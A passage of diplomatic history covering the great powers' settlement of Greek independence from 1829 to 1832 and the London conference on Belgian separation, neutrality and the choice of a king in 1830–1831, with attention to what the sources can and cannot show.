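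The officials gave several reasons for leaving the sultan on his throne. Dmitrii Dashkov, in a memorandum for a committee of senior officials, argued that Russia already stretched from the White Sea to the Danube and from Kamchatka to the Vistula, and that very few additions would be useful to it. He argued that it needed secure borders and influence over its neighbours, which it could get more easily if the Ottoman Empire survived. Others expected that if the empire collapsed, Russia would have to share the remains with the other powers and might exchange a weak neighbour for a stronger one. Nesselrode wrote that the other powers might be helpless for the moment but would soon combine against Russia, and that this would "inevitably kindle a general war in Europe".

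These were internal papers, so their writers had no need to reassure foreigners. But Nesselrode's memorandum and the committee's protocol are both dated 16 September, two days after Count Alexey Orlov signed the peace for Russia at Adrianople. The news could not yet have reached St Petersburg. The papers are therefore good evidence of what the government wanted, but they cannot have stopped Diebitsch. He had his own reasons to make peace quickly, since disease had badly thinned his army. In 1833 Nesselrode boasted to the tsar that a single word would have erased Turkey from among the governments of Europe. The boast flattered the tsar and left out the state of the army.

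The self-denying clause did not prevent Russia from making gains in the Treaty of Adrianople of 14 September 1829. Russia took some territory in the Caucasus and control of the mouths of the Danube. The sultan opened the Straits to merchant ships, confirmed Serbia's autonomy and agreed to pay Russia a large indemnity, and Russian troops stayed in Moldavia and Wallachia as security. In the text that The Spectator, a London weekly, printed that October, the two principalities were to have a "national and independent administration", but in practice they were now closer to being Russian protectorates.

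In Article 10, the sultan accepted the treaty of 1827 and the protocol of 22 March 1829, including the Arta–Volos line. The conference had decided these terms, but a Russian army forced him to accept them.

### Independence, with less land

Article 10 was awkward for Britain and France. If Greece owed its self-government to a Russian peace treaty, Russia might claim a special right to protect it, as it had long done in the principalities. But on 9 September, five days before the peace, the Porte had promised in a declaration to the British and French ambassadors to accept whatever the London conference decided about carrying out the treaty of 1827. The Porte presumably hoped that the conference would treat it better than Diebitsch would.

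When the conference met on 3 February 1830, its British and French members first asked Lieven how he interpreted article 10. He replied that it did not affect the rights of Russia's allies and would not obstruct anything the three courts might agree on. Aberdeen then presented the Ottoman declaration. In a meeting with only two other men, Lieven had given up a legal advantage that Russia had won in a war. This episode comes closer than any other in the Greek negotiations to what admirers of the Concert say it could do. Russia could make this concession easily, however, because it kept its gains in the Caucasus and on the Danube.

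The three powers then made Greece fully independent. Capodistrias had objected to paying tribute, but the change of view in London and Vienna mattered more. According to the PA Hellenic Foundation, Wellington and Metternich came to support independence because they thought Russia would have more influence over a merely autonomous Greece. The sultan had just lost a war to Russia and could hardly protect a vassal from it.

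In return, the Porte got a smaller Greece. The new frontier ran from the mouth of the Aspropotamos in the west to the mouth of the Spercheios in the east. It left Acarnania and much of Aetolia to the sultan, though people there had fought in the revolt. According to Wagstaff, the opposition politician Lord Grey had first suggested such a line in September 1829, as a compromise between the one France and Russia preferred and the one Wellington preferred. The smaller Greece also suited Britain because it kept the new state further from the Ionian Islands, a British protectorate off the west coast.

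The rest of the protocol was a mixture of the practical and the hopeful:

- Greece would be a hereditary monarchy, under a prince from outside the ruling families of the three powers.
- Both sides would grant an amnesty, and Muslims who wished to stay in Greece would keep their property. The treaty of 1827 had aimed at complete separation of the two peoples.
- People on either side of the line who wanted to leave could do so, and the Porte would allow its Greek subjects a year to sell up.
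- Greek and Ottoman forces would withdraw behind the line.
- Three commissioners, one from each power, would mark the frontier within six months and settle disagreements by majority vote. The conference kept Greek and Ottoman commissioners out of it, for fear that they would clash.

In this protocol, each power reserved the right to guarantee Greek independence if it chose. Wagstaff overstates the text by writing that each power gave a guarantee. The firm guarantee came in 1832.

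### Leopold accepts and withdraws

In a second protocol of the same day, the conference chose Prince Leopold of Saxe-Coburg to rule Greece. Leopold was a German living in England and the widower of Princess Charlotte, who had been second in line to the British throne. He accepted in February 1830 but kept bargaining for a guaranteed loan, which the conference promised him on 20 February, and for a better frontier.

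Capodistrias wrote to Leopold that the Greeks were unhappy with the terms, and urged him to join the Orthodox Church and to seek Acarnania, Crete and Samos. Leopold withdrew on 21 May, explaining that he would not force on the Greeks a settlement that foreigners had made against their wishes. The objection was fair, because his first task as ruler would have been to order Greek soldiers out of districts they held. He also had personal motives. George IV was dying and Leopold's niece, Princess Victoria, would soon be heir to the throne, so some contemporaries suspected him of hoping for a regency in England. A year later he took the Belgian throne.

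The conference had no second candidate ready. In July a revolution in Paris replaced the French king. In November Wellington's government fell, and the same ambassadors also began dealing with Belgium. Lieven was the only signatory of the 1827 treaty still taking part.

The commissioners also found that the map the conference had used in February 1830 was defective, and that the frontier in the protocol did not match the rivers and mountains of central Greece. They tried to adjust the line but gave up. William Leake, an officer who had travelled all over northern Greece, was in London when the conference drew the line, but nobody at the Foreign Office consulted him.

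Lord Grey was now prime minister, with Lord Palmerston as foreign secretary. Grey had suggested the short frontier, but under his government Britain went back to the long one. On 26 September 1831 the conference told the ambassadors in Constantinople to reopen the frontier question, ask for the Arta–Volos line and offer the Porte compensation for the land and the lost tribute.

The Greek government was meanwhile losing control of the country. The Mani, a mountainous district in the southern Peloponnese, had been in revolt since May. The shipowning islands of Hydra and Spetses were demanding huge sums for their part in the war, and the Cyclades refused to obey the government. On 9 October, thirteen days after the protocol, two members of the Mavromichalis family killed Capodistrias in Nafplio. He had imprisoned the family's leader. Ottoman garrisons were still in Athens and on Euboea. The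 conference had declared Greece independent twenty months earlier, but the country still had no ruler or usable frontier, and no money had arrived. Capodistrias had made many enemies himself, but the delay had left him governing a state whose future ruler, size and income were uncertain.

### Otto, the loan and the last bargain with the Porte

The three powers turned to Bavaria, whose king, Ludwig I, admired the Greeks and did not belong to any of the three powers' ruling families. On 7 May 1832 Palmerston, Talleyrand, Lieven and a second Russian envoy signed a convention with Ludwig's representative that gave the Greek throne to his second son, Otto. Otto was sixteen, so three regents chosen by his father would govern until he turned twenty in June 1835. He would be a king, whereas Leopold was to have been only a "Sovereign Prince". The crowns of Greece and Bavaria could never pass to the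 same person. The three powers guaranteed Greek independence without the reservations of 1830.

The financial clauses were stricter. The three powers would guarantee a loan of 60 million francs, or about £2.4 million, in three equal instalments, and each would be answerable for a third of the interest and repayments. The tsar could commit himself at once, but the British and French kings had to ask their parliaments. Each year Greece had to put its revenues towards the debt before it spent anything else, and the three powers' diplomats in the country would make sure it did. Greece would also pay for up to 3,500 Bavarian soldiers to replace the French troops.

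Otto's kingdom still had no agreed frontier. Wagstaff attributes the Porte's consent to one to its hope of allied support against Mehmet Ali, who had fought the Greeks for the sultan but had since invaded Syria. In the settlement signed at Constantinople on 21 July 1832, the Porte accepted the Arta–Volos line in return for 40 million piastres. The negotiators could not agree on Lamia, at the eastern end of the frontier, and the London conference gave it to Greece on 30 August, according to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Treaties and Protocols*. This time Greek and Ottoman commissioners joined those of the three powers to mark the line, and they took until December 1835 to exchange the final maps.

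The Porte had refused mediation in 1827 and lost a fleet, a war and a province. Yet it kept some bargaining power throughout, because the conference needed its signature. It used this to obtain a smaller Greece in 1830, and money in return for accepting a larger one in 1832. The Greeks had less bargaining power. Their representatives spoke to the ambassadors at Poros, and Capodistrias sent memoranda and protests, but no Greek sat in the London conference or signed any of its main decisions. The convention of May 1832 describes the three powers as "duly authorised for this purpose by the Greek nation" to offer Otto the crown. The Foundation of the Hellenic World makes clear that a Greek assembly approved him only after the powers had chosen him. Ten days after the Constantinople settlement, the three powers' representatives in Greece sent the foreign minister, Spyridon Trikoupis, a confidential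 copy of the articles on Greece's frontier. The May convention had already provided that any compensation to the sultan would come out of the loan, which the Greeks would have to repay.

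## Belgium, August to December 1830: from the fear of war to agreed independence

William I lost most of Belgium within about a month of his army's retreat from Brussels. A provisional government declared independence on 4 October 1830 and the Belgians elected a National Congress on 3 November, according to Van Eenoo (2009). By 27 October the king held only the fortresses of Antwerp, Maastricht and Luxembourg. His troops bombarded the town of Antwerp at the end of the month, and Hall (1912), in *England and the Orléans Monarchy*, describes how unpopular this made the king's eldest son, the Prince of Orange. Until then the powers had considered the prince the safest ruler for a separate Belgium.

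William could not retake the country alone, so he asked the other governments for troops. He had a claim on them, since their treaties had created his kingdom. He also had family ties to Prussia, whose king was his brother-in-law, and to Russia, since the Prince of Orange had married into its imperial family.

A general war could have started in two ways. If Prussia marched in to help William, France might march against Prussia, which would then call on Russia and Austria. Or France might use the revolt to annex Belgium, which Britain and Prussia would probably resist by force.

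### What each power feared and could do

Frederick William III of Prussia moved troops to the Belgian border, partly because he feared that the unrest would spread to his own lands. In response, the French foreign minister, Molé, arranged to meet the Prussian ambassador, Werther, at a private house, because Werther had no official credentials to the new French government. Molé told him that France would treat the entry of a Prussian army into the Low Countries as an act of war.

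Molé presented this as a principle that France would not interfere in the internal affairs of other nations and expected the same of everyone else. The principle suited France, because the Belgians had already won and would keep what they had if nobody intervened. Metternich compared the doctrine to thieves complaining about the interference of the police. France did not apply it everywhere. Hall shows that its government let Spanish exiles gather on French soil to frighten the king of Spain into recognising Louis Philippe, whom the July revolution had put on the throne.

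Louis Philippe did not want a war. Republicans and admirers of Napoleon in Paris were calling for the union of Belgium with France, and one political club equipped a battalion that set off for the northern frontier. But the king believed that the other powers would never tolerate an invasion and that his army was in no condition to fight a coalition. Rendall notes that many French troops were away in Algeria and Greece and that the loyalty of those at home was doubtful. To reassure foreign governments, the king sent Talleyrand, who had represented France at the Congress of Vienna, to London as ambassador. Talleyrand arrived on 24 September.

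France's threat was therefore weaker than it sounded. Hall thinks it made Frederick William give up the idea of marching, but the Prussian evidence in Rendall suggests he needed little persuading. Prussia would have taken the full force of a French attack, and it could not mobilise as fast as France. It also needed soldiers to police the Rhineland, and its leaders feared Britain would side with France if fighting began. Christian Bernstorff, the foreign minister, told the Dutch they could not ask Prussia to fight both France and four million Belgians on its own. Rendall thinks Prussia had other reasons besides weakness. Frederick William hated war, and he wrote in October that only the great powers together could judge the situation. Prussian officials also thought the public would support a war only if France attacked first.

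William had given Prussia little reason to make sacrifices for him. Grüner (1977), in *Die belgisch-luxemburgische Frage im Spannungsfeld europäischer Politik 1830-1839*, describes how William's government had spent fifteen years trying to act as an almost great power. The treaties of 1815 opened the Rhine to shipping as far as the sea, but the Dutch claimed that the mouths of the river were no longer part of the Rhine and charged tolls there, which fell mostly on Prussian trade. In January 1829 the Dutch foreign minister, Verstolk, suggested in a memorandum for the king, which the Prussians may never have seen, that the Netherlands might one day take Prussia's place among the five powers.

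Austria could do even less. Metternich regarded the Belgians as rebels against a lawful king, but he told his ambassador in London that Austria's task was to suppress any rising in Italy. The Belgian revolt was an early test of the agreement he and Nesselrode had made in August at Carlsbad in Bohemia, to leave the new French government alone as long as it respected the treaties and did not stir up unrest in neighbouring countries.

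In Britain, Wellington called the revolt a "devilish bad business". His government sympathised with William but did not intend to reconquer Belgium for him. According to Hall, it was prepared to accept Belgium's complete separation from the Netherlands as an accomplished fact, provided the fortresses against France remained effective. Britain's position mattered a great deal to the other powers. Frederick William waited for London's approval before considering William's request, and Rendall thinks that Britain would have turned against whichever of France and Prussia attacked first.

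Tsar Nicholas I was the ruler most eager to send troops. He had relatives and money in the Netherlands, but according to Rendall his main motive was to put down a revolt that threatened every monarchy in Europe. Although he was short of funds and cholera was spreading through Russia, he kept mobilising until late November. His officials expected the army to be ready by the end of the year.

### Why the ambassadors met in London

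No government sent troops in response to William's appeal. In October Aberdeen proposed on Britain's behalf that the powers confer instead, and the others agreed. They then argued about where to meet. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* reports that Nicholas preferred London, while Metternich wanted Vienna.

The French pressed hard to hold the conference in Paris. Aberdeen seemed willing, but Wellington refused to consider it. He argued that the matter was urgent and that in Paris the envoys would insist on referring every question to their governments, whereas in London he could get them to agree to what Britain and France proposed. He also considered Paris too unsettled. On 25 October, with the Austrian and Prussian ambassadors present, he told Talleyrand that the other powers all agreed with him. Molé then told the British ambassador that the French public so disliked Talleyrand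 that letting him negotiate on Belgium would bring down the government. Hall suspects that Molé wanted the leading part for himself. Molé left office in a change of ministry at the end of October, and the French dropped their objection.

London was close to Brussels, and three of the five powers were already meeting in London on Greece. Fuehr writes that the other two, Austria and Prussia, specially appointed their delegates. But in the first protocol, printed in a collection of papers by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the five courts say they acted through ambassadors and ministers already accredited in London. Its signatories were Aberdeen, Talleyrand, Esterházy for Austria, Bülow for Prussia and Matuszewic for Russia. Austria later sent a second delegate, Wessenberg, who often ignored Metternich's instructions.

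The governments had agreed on where to hold the conference but not on its purpose. William had invited them to discuss with him how to end the troubles in his states, and he expected help against the rebels. Metternich complained that he could not tell whether the conference was supposed to justify intervention, mediate between two parties or give up the role of arbitrator altogether.

### An armistice between a king and his rebels

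At their first sitting, on 4 November, the envoys called on both sides to stop fighting completely and to withdraw within ten days behind the line that, before the treaty of 30 May 1814, had separated the Dutch state from the territory it later acquired. They added that these terms would not prejudge the questions they still had to settle.

But the choice of line made this hard to believe. It was roughly the frontier between the old Dutch republic and the Belgian provinces before the union. William would have to remove his troops from the part of his kingdom that had rebelled, and the Belgians would have to stay out of the rest, as if the two were already separate countries, although the conference had not said that they were.

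Two commissioners, the British diplomat Cartwright and Talleyrand's secretary Bresson, brought the proposal to Brussels on the evening of 7 November. The provisional government was barely six weeks old, and no great power recognised it. It accepted the proposal on 10 November and thanked the powers for what it called their entirely philanthropic mission. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* argues that the call for a ceasefire in effect acknowledged the Belgians as a warring party and gave them equal status in the negotiations. William had hoped to sit beside the five powers as their equal, but he received the same demands as his rebellious subjects.

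The two sides were equal on the battlefield but much less so in the conference. William's ambassador, Falck, attended several sittings, including those of 17 November, but no Belgian did. That day the envoys adopted two protocols and gave them to the commissioners, Cartwright and Bresson, the first as open instructions and the second as confidential information. In the second, as printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, they told the commissioners to press the Belgians to accept an armistice line that William wanted, with some exchange of territory. If that failed, the commissioners were to help the two sides find another line, but Dutch troops would in any case keep Maastricht and two smaller fortresses on the Meuse. According to an editor's note, the Belgian government knew nothing of the second protocol when it accepted the armistice.

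William had asked how long the truce would last. The envoys answered that it should have no time limit, because they wanted to end the hatred between the two peoples and did not want to set a date for its return. They also said they regarded the armistice as a commitment to the five powers, and that the powers now had the right to supervise it. A Dutch or Belgian commander who resumed fighting would therefore break a promise to all five, and neither side could cancel the armistice by giving notice to the other. The Belgians objected to an indefinite truce, and on 10 December the conference tried to reassure them by guaranteeing the armistice and taking up their complaints about the river Scheldt.

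The Scheldt was Antwerp's route to the sea, and the Dutch controlled its mouth. In late November a French diplomat at The Hague reported that William had ordered his forces to stop fighting and lift the blockade. But William kept obstructing shipping on the river. The Belgians formally accepted the armistice only on 15 December, in a declaration printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, on the understanding that navigation would be completely free. The two sides also disagreed about the armistice line. The Belgians claimed that Dutch Flanders, a strip of land south of the estuary, had not belonged to the Dutch in May 1814.

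Neither side kept the armistice fully. On 27 December the envoys again asked William to open the river, and in January they learned that Belgian troops had taken up positions around Maastricht. The September fighting in Brussels did not recur, however, and the Belgians used the time to build a state. On 24 November their Congress voted to exclude the whole House of Orange-Nassau from the throne, which ended any realistic hope of separating the two countries while keeping both under one family.

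### A new government in Britain

The British government fell while the armistice was still under discussion, for reasons that had little to do with Belgium. On 2 November Wellington spoke against any reform of parliament. A fortnight later he lost a vote on the royal finances and resigned. Grey replaced him, with Palmerston as foreign secretary. Aberdeen still signed for Britain on 17 November, but Palmerston had taken over by December.

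Wellington's government had already accepted that Belgium and the Netherlands might separate completely, so *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* seems to overstate the change when it treats their union as British doctrine until Palmerston's arrival. The government's public tone was still hostile, and the King's Speech of 2 November called the Belgians "revolted subjects". Palmerston was freer to treat separation as a solution because he had not helped make the peace of 1815 and, as a Whig minister, had less reason to defend William.

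On a visit to Paris in 1829, Palmerston had listened to the leading liberals and come away convinced that they meant to extend France to the Rhine at the first opportunity. One of the most outspoken, General Sébastiani, became French foreign minister in the same month that Palmerston took office. On 1 December the French chamber voted money for a larger army. Palmerston wanted a stable Belgium because an unstable one might fall to France, a concern much like Castlereagh's in 1815.

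### Did the Polish rising stop Russia?

Since 1815 the tsar had ruled most of Poland as a separate kingdom, with its own constitution and army. On 29 November 1830 a revolt broke out in Warsaw. The rebels drove out the viceroy, Grand Duke Constantine, who eventually retreated across the frontier with his Russian troops. Nicholas now had to fight a war within his own empire, and many historians have concluded that only the revolt prevented him from going to war over Belgium.

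They have some evidence. Russia was still mobilising when the revolt began, and Nicholas had written that he was prepared to act alone if he had the chance. But Rendall points out that at almost the same time Russia was telling the Dutch and its own allies that it would intervene only with the allies' consent. Lieven gave Palmerston and Talleyrand a similar assurance. Rendall thinks Nicholas was mobilising mainly to push the other powers into joint action and to be ready for it if they agreed.

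In letters to the tsar in October, Nesselrode argued that Russia needed its allies, above all Britain, to keep France in check or to defeat it if war came. Prussia did not have enough troops even to put down the Belgians, let alone to stop the French. In his annual report the following April, he wrote that the tsar had recognised that any intervention must be "unanimous". The October letters are much better evidence, because Nesselrode wrote them before the Polish revolt, which he could not have known would happen. By April the Russian army was fighting in Poland, and he had every reason to describe inaction as a policy.

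Geography also supports Rendall. Nicholas thought that so late in the year he could send an army only by land, and the route to Belgium ran through Prussia. Frederick William had turned down the Dutch appeal well before the Polish rising and was unlikely to let a Russian army start the war he was trying to avoid. This argument holds even if the tsar's promises to consult his allies were insincere. It is weaker for the spring of 1831, when Russia might have sent troops by sea and the Prussians might have changed their minds.

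So the rising probably did not prevent a Russian invasion in the winter of 1830, because Russia could hardly have launched one, but it did weaken Russia at the conference. Nicholas could no longer use his mobilised army to press the other powers, and Metternich could no longer rely on Russian support for William. The rising also made a war started by France more likely, because France had less to fear from moving into Belgium while the Russian army was tied down. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* lists the weakness of the Eastern courts, along with reports of French rearmament, among Palmerston's reasons for acting quickly to settle Belgium's future.

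### The protocol of 20 December

Five days after the Belgians accepted the armistice, the envoys met to decide what should follow it. Hall writes that Talleyrand proposed independence and that the Eastern courts' representatives withdrew their objections after seven hours of discussion. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* gives the main credit to Palmerston. Talleyrand wanted the decision so that he could show the French public that a revolution had broken up part of the hated settlement of 1815, while Palmerston wanted it to remove the excuse for a French annexation.

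In the protocol, most of which survives in the papers of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the five powers declared that the attempt to merge the two countries had failed and could never succeed. Since the union no longer served its purpose, they needed other arrangements that would. They would look for a way to combine the "future independence" of Belgium with the treaties, the security of other states and the balance of power in Europe. On this reasoning, the union had only been a means of keeping the peace, and the powers that had created it could replace it. This let the Eastern courts accept Belgian independence without approving of revolution.

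The envoys attached conditions. Belgium would remain bound by the obligations to the rest of Europe that it had shared as part of the Netherlands, and the new arrangements would not affect the rights of William and the German Confederation in Luxembourg. The envoys had already ruled in November that Luxembourg was a separate matter, and had approved when their commissioners kept any mention of it out of the Belgian replies.

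The conference invited the provisional government to send commissioners to London, where it would consult and hear them, but it did not offer them a vote or recognise their government. The five powers had told William that he could take part in their deliberations, and the rule they had adopted in 1818 gave him that right. Yet on 20 December they decided to break up his kingdom without his ambassador, Falck, present. The protocol of that sitting lists only the five powers' own representatives, who agreed to send Falck a copy.

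Falck and a colleague signed a note of protest in which King William denied that he was bound by an armistice the powers had proposed in entirely different circumstances. William's position was awkward, however, because both chambers of his parliament had voted for the principle of separation at the end of September. The conference later used that vote against him.

The Belgians were not satisfied either. On 3 January 1831 their diplomatic committee replied that it could not see how Belgium owed anything under treaties in which the country had taken no part. It warned that a weak and unhappy Belgium would collapse as the settlement of 1815 had. It said that an independent state needed immediate freedom of navigation on the Scheldt, the river's left bank, the whole of Limburg, and Luxembourg, subject to Luxembourg's ties with the German Confederation.

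## Belgium, January to July 1831: neutrality, a promise of no gains, and a king

The envoys at the conference told their commissioners in Brussels to return the Belgian note of 3 January. In their letter, which the Belgian Chamber of Representatives later printed, they wrote that the Belgians were claiming a right of conquest, which the powers had renounced for themselves and could not grant to anyone else.

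The armistice was also close to collapse over the Scheldt and Maastricht. On 9 January the conference told William to open the river by the 20th and the Belgians to pull back from Maastricht. Talleyrand recalls in *Mémoires du prince de Talleyrand* that some of his colleagues wanted to use the Prussian army at Maastricht. He refused, and they threatened instead to blockade the Belgian ports with British and French ships. William and the Belgians both gave way. In a note printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, William's ambassadors protested that no meeting of envoys, however powerful their states, could settle the territory of other peoples. They added that the king would, for the moment, remain a "spectator" of the shipping on the river.

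### The Bases of Separation

On 20 January the envoys took up the terms of separation. They gave Holland all the territory the Dutch republic had held in 1790, before the wars with revolutionary France. Belgium would get the rest of the kingdom of 1815 except Luxembourg, which would stay with William's family and in the German Confederation. The 1790 borders would have left each country with pieces of land inside the other, so the five powers would arrange exchanges to join up each side's territory.

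Neither side had asked for exactly this border. William had proposed the line of 1790 plus the Limburg districts around Maastricht and Roermond, which his ambassador described as unimportant and mostly infertile. The Belgians had asked for much more land in their note of 3 January.

The envoys liked the 1790 borders because they could present them as a matter of record. Talleyrand wrote to his own government that geography showed what Holland and Belgium had been before the union, so the conference had not intervened in anybody's affairs. But the choice of 1790 favoured the Dutch. In 1795 they had ceded the left bank of the Scheldt and their rights in Limburg to France, and the Belgians argued that Holland still held the land it had received in exchange.

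A week later, *Protocole n° 12 de la Conférence tenue au Foreign-Office le 27 janvier* added articles on debt and trade. Wessenberg and Matuszewic drafted them because Talleyrand and the other envoys knew little about the subject. Belgium would take on about half of the kingdom's debt, though most of it had been Dutch before the union. In return, Belgians could go on trading with the Dutch colonies. London merchants told Talleyrand that this trade had built up Belgian industry, but his foreign minister, Sébastiani, thought it worth little. Talleyrand also reported an English opinion that if Belgium took on less, the Dutch would be left with more debt than they could survive.

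The complete text, the Bases of Separation, had eighteen articles, which is probably why both *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* and Fuehr (1915), in *The Neutrality of Belgium*, call it the "Eighteen Articles". That name properly belongs to another eighteen-article text, which the conference adopted on 26 June. The two texts differ on most of the points the Dutch and the Belgians cared about.

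### Who thought of neutrality?

The January terms also made Belgium "a perpetually neutral state". The five powers guaranteed its neutrality and the integrity and inviolability of its territory. Belgium in turn had to stay neutral towards all other states and not disturb their internal peace. The powers had already recognised Switzerland as permanently neutral in 1815, but they imposed neutrality on Belgium, which had not asked for it.

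The protocol does not record who proposed this, and historians have credited three different men.

Talleyrand claimed credit for neutrality, saying that he had thought about it for several days and carried it at the sitting of 20 January with strong support from Palmerston. He told Paris that neutrality overturned the system of 1815, because the thirteen Belgian fortresses that threatened France would lose their purpose.

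*The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* credits Palmerston with the idea of Belgian neutrality. In this account, he had been willing to let Belgium administer Luxembourg if that helped the Prince of Orange to the throne. Talleyrand found out, objected, and demanded Luxembourg or part of Belgium for France. Palmerston then proposed neutrality to keep the new state from falling under French control, and Talleyrand was the main critic of the proposal.

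The Belgian scholar Ernest Nys, whom Fuehr quotes, found an earlier version by Matuszewic. In a draft of 15 November 1830, Matuszewic suggested that the five powers jointly guarantee Belgium and that none of them enter it without the consent of the other four. He and Lieven pressed for neutrality again on 20 December, as a barrier against France.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Matuszewic has the earliest document, although his draft would have allowed one power to occupy Belgium with the others' permission, which falls some way short of neutrality. The evidence for January favours Talleyrand. In his dispatch of 21 January he reminded Sébastiani that he had set out the idea in another dispatch on the 10th, which Sébastiani could easily have checked. Palmerston's letter about the sitting, which Fuehr prints, also supports this, since Palmerston was sure that Talleyrand was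 "secretly delighted" to have neutrality established. Palmerston resisted only what Talleyrand tried to get in return. Fuehr thinks that the British cabinet invented the scheme and used the Russians, who owed Britain money, to promote it, but he cites no document for this and was writing as a partisan of Germany.

Each government had its own reason to agree, which probably mattered more. France would no longer face a hostile fortress line. Britain would keep France away from the coast opposite its own. Russia would have its barrier. Lieven reported another of Palmerston's arguments, that the Belgians were a restless people who should be confined to trade and industry, where they would compete with France. The Prussian envoy, Bülow, held out longest against a final article that let the powers consider extending neutrality to neighbouring countries. He guessed correctly that Talleyrand hoped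 to use the article later to make Luxembourg neutral.

Talleyrand also explained why neutrality might last. If France fought Britain, France and Germany would both want Belgium left alone. If France fought Germany and Britain stayed out, Britain would defend Belgium. Either way, some strong state would have a selfish reason to uphold Belgium's neutrality, provided, he added, that France was always the first to respect it. He did not discuss a German attack on Belgium.

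### Talleyrand's bid for land and the promise of no gains

According to Palmerston's letter, Talleyrand fought "like a dragon" that week for changes to the frontier in France's favour. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* adds that he suggested compensation on the Rhine. Talleyrand's memoirs leave out these demands.

Palmerston answered that relations between Britain and France did not rest on conquest. He would not let France expand towards the Channel, and he insisted that it should not get "even a cabbage garden or a vineyard". He could hold firm because Austria would not tolerate any French gain in Belgium, the other Eastern courts agreed with it, and Louis Philippe would have had no friends left if he had quarrelled with Britain. Palmerston joked that the envoys had starved Talleyrand into agreement, as is done with juries, and said that he gave in between nine and ten at night.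 Talleyrand told Paris the next day that the sitting had lasted eight and a half hours, but a few weeks later he gave the figure as ten and a half.

In the same protocol, according to the French text printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the five powers declared that they would seek no increase of territory, exclusive influence or separate advantage in the Belgian arrangements. A similar promise over Greece had covered only gains "in this arrangement". The Belgian promise extended to all circumstances that might yet arise, which on a literal reading included every future crisis. Fuehr's English version makes this extension less clear.

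The promise carried no penalty, and the French government was already considering a plan that would have broken it. Within days the Comte de Flahaut arrived in London from Paris with a proposal to partition Belgium, which went no further. On the way he had passed the courier carrying the news of neutrality. Fuehr attributes the plan to Talleyrand and describes it as a division among France, Holland and Prussia, with Antwerp as a free port unless Britain wanted it. But Talleyrand prints a letter to Sébastiani in which he argues strongly against partition, mainly because it would give the British a foothold on the continent. He chose which letters to publish, but he probably didn't invent this one, since it includes the unflattering admission that he would have preferred land on the Rhine.

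Palmerston had already refused Talleyrand's request for land before anyone signed the declaration, so the declaration was not what stopped France, but it put the refusal in writing over the French ambassador's signature. France could no longer ask for land without breaking its word to the four other governments, which had limited themselves in the same way. Less than a fortnight later, Talleyrand himself appealed to the declaration when his colleagues wanted a further promise about the throne.

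### A crown for the Duc de Nemours

The powers left the choice of king to the Belgian Congress, but they all had views about the result. Russia had told its envoys to accept only a prince of William's family. The British government also preferred William's son, the Prince of Orange, and its commissioner in Brussels, Lord Ponsonby, promoted his candidacy. French ministers feared that electing Leopold of Saxe-Coburg would look like a humiliating concession to Britain. They suggested a prince of Naples, whom some Belgians dismissed as having nothing to bring but macaroni and Capuchin friars, or Otto of Bavaria, the boy who later became king of Greece.

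The Duke of Leuchtenberg's candidacy alarmed the French government. His father had been Napoleon's stepson, and a Bonapartist king in Brussels would have encouraged Louis Philippe's enemies at home. By late January Leuchtenberg was gaining support, so the pro-French members of the Congress put forward Louis Philippe's second son, the Duc de Nemours, as the only man they thought could beat him.

On 5 January Sébastiani promised Talleyrand that France would refuse the crown for Nemours "without hesitation", and Talleyrand repeated the promise in London. Talleyrand's former secretary, Bresson, was supposed to be acting in Brussels for all five powers. But he made a quick visit to Paris at the end of the month and came back to campaign for Nemours.

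On 1 February Palmerston proposed a rule, taken from the March 1829 protocol on Greece, that no member of the five ruling families could become king of the Belgians. Talleyrand refused to sign, saying that the promise of 20 January already covered the point and that the new text was plainly aimed at France. Louis Philippe's sister, Madame Adélaïde, sent Talleyrand the better argument that the powers had been choosing the ruler of Greece themselves, whereas the Belgians were supposed to choose their own. The other four powers signed without France.

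To win the votes of members from Limburg and Luxembourg, Bresson let it be known in Brussels that France did not accept the protocol of 27 January. The Congress voted on 3 February.

| Candidate | First ballot | Second ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Duc de Nemours | 89 | 97 |
| Duke of Leuchtenberg | 67 | 74 |
| Archduke Charles of Austria | 35 | 21 |

Nemours won on the second ballot with 97 votes, the minimum he needed. Bresson pointed out to Talleyrand that twenty of those votes came from Luxembourg, which the January terms left outside Belgium. If France accepted those terms, it would undermine the election of its own prince.

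The British cabinet met on 6 February for more than three hours. According to Talleyrand, every minister agreed that Britain must go to war at once if France accepted the Belgian crown. Palmerston had told him the same, and Ponsonby had spent hours warning the Belgians that a French king meant a general war. The other ambassadors said their governments would follow Britain's lead. At seven that evening Talleyrand received a dispatch in which Sébastiani refused the crown, and took it straight to Grey and Palmerston.

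The French courier had left for Brussels with the refusal on 4 February, four hours before news of the election reached Paris by telegraph. So Louis Philippe had decided to refuse before he could have heard of the cabinet's decision of the 6th, though he already knew in general terms what Britain thought. It is less clear whether he had ever meant to accept. Metternich was certain that the king had run the intrigue himself. Talleyrand believed that the king was sincere, but he also prints a letter of 5 February in which Bresson begins by celebrating a victory and treats the reign of "our young and amiable prince" as settled. When Talleyrand asked for an explanation, Bresson replied that he would rather give the details in person. Most likely, the French government wanted to defeat Leuchtenberg, used Nemours to do it, and let its agent go further than was safe.

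In return, Britain conceded what France most wanted, the exclusion of Leuchtenberg. On 7 February the conference declared that it would not recognise him. Talleyrand describes this as a bargain, since he and Flahaut had promised that France would refuse the crown for Nemours to get Leuchtenberg excluded. He was therefore horrified to learn on the 10th that Louis-Philippe was putting off his official answer to the Belgian delegation in Paris, and he hid the dispatch from Palmerston. The king formally refused later that month.

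The five dynasties were kept off the Belgian throne, although their exclusion never became an agreed rule. France never had to sign it, because the threat of war and the bargain over Leuchtenberg had the same effect. Ministers in London doubted that a general promise of no exclusive influence would keep out a French prince, and the conduct of the French agent in Brussels suggests that they were right. Bresson then refused to deliver the protocol of 7 February, and the conference stopped treating him as its commissioner.

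### The protocol of 19 February

The Belgian Congress had meanwhile rejected the January frontier. On 1 February it adopted a protest by 163 votes to 9, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. The members insisted that the powers keep their November promise that the armistice would not prejudge any question. They argued that only the Congress could agree to Belgium's borders, and that Luxembourg and most of Limburg had belonged to the old Belgian provinces and had joined the revolution of their own accord. They claimed these lands by postliminium, a state's right to recover what it owned before a conquest.

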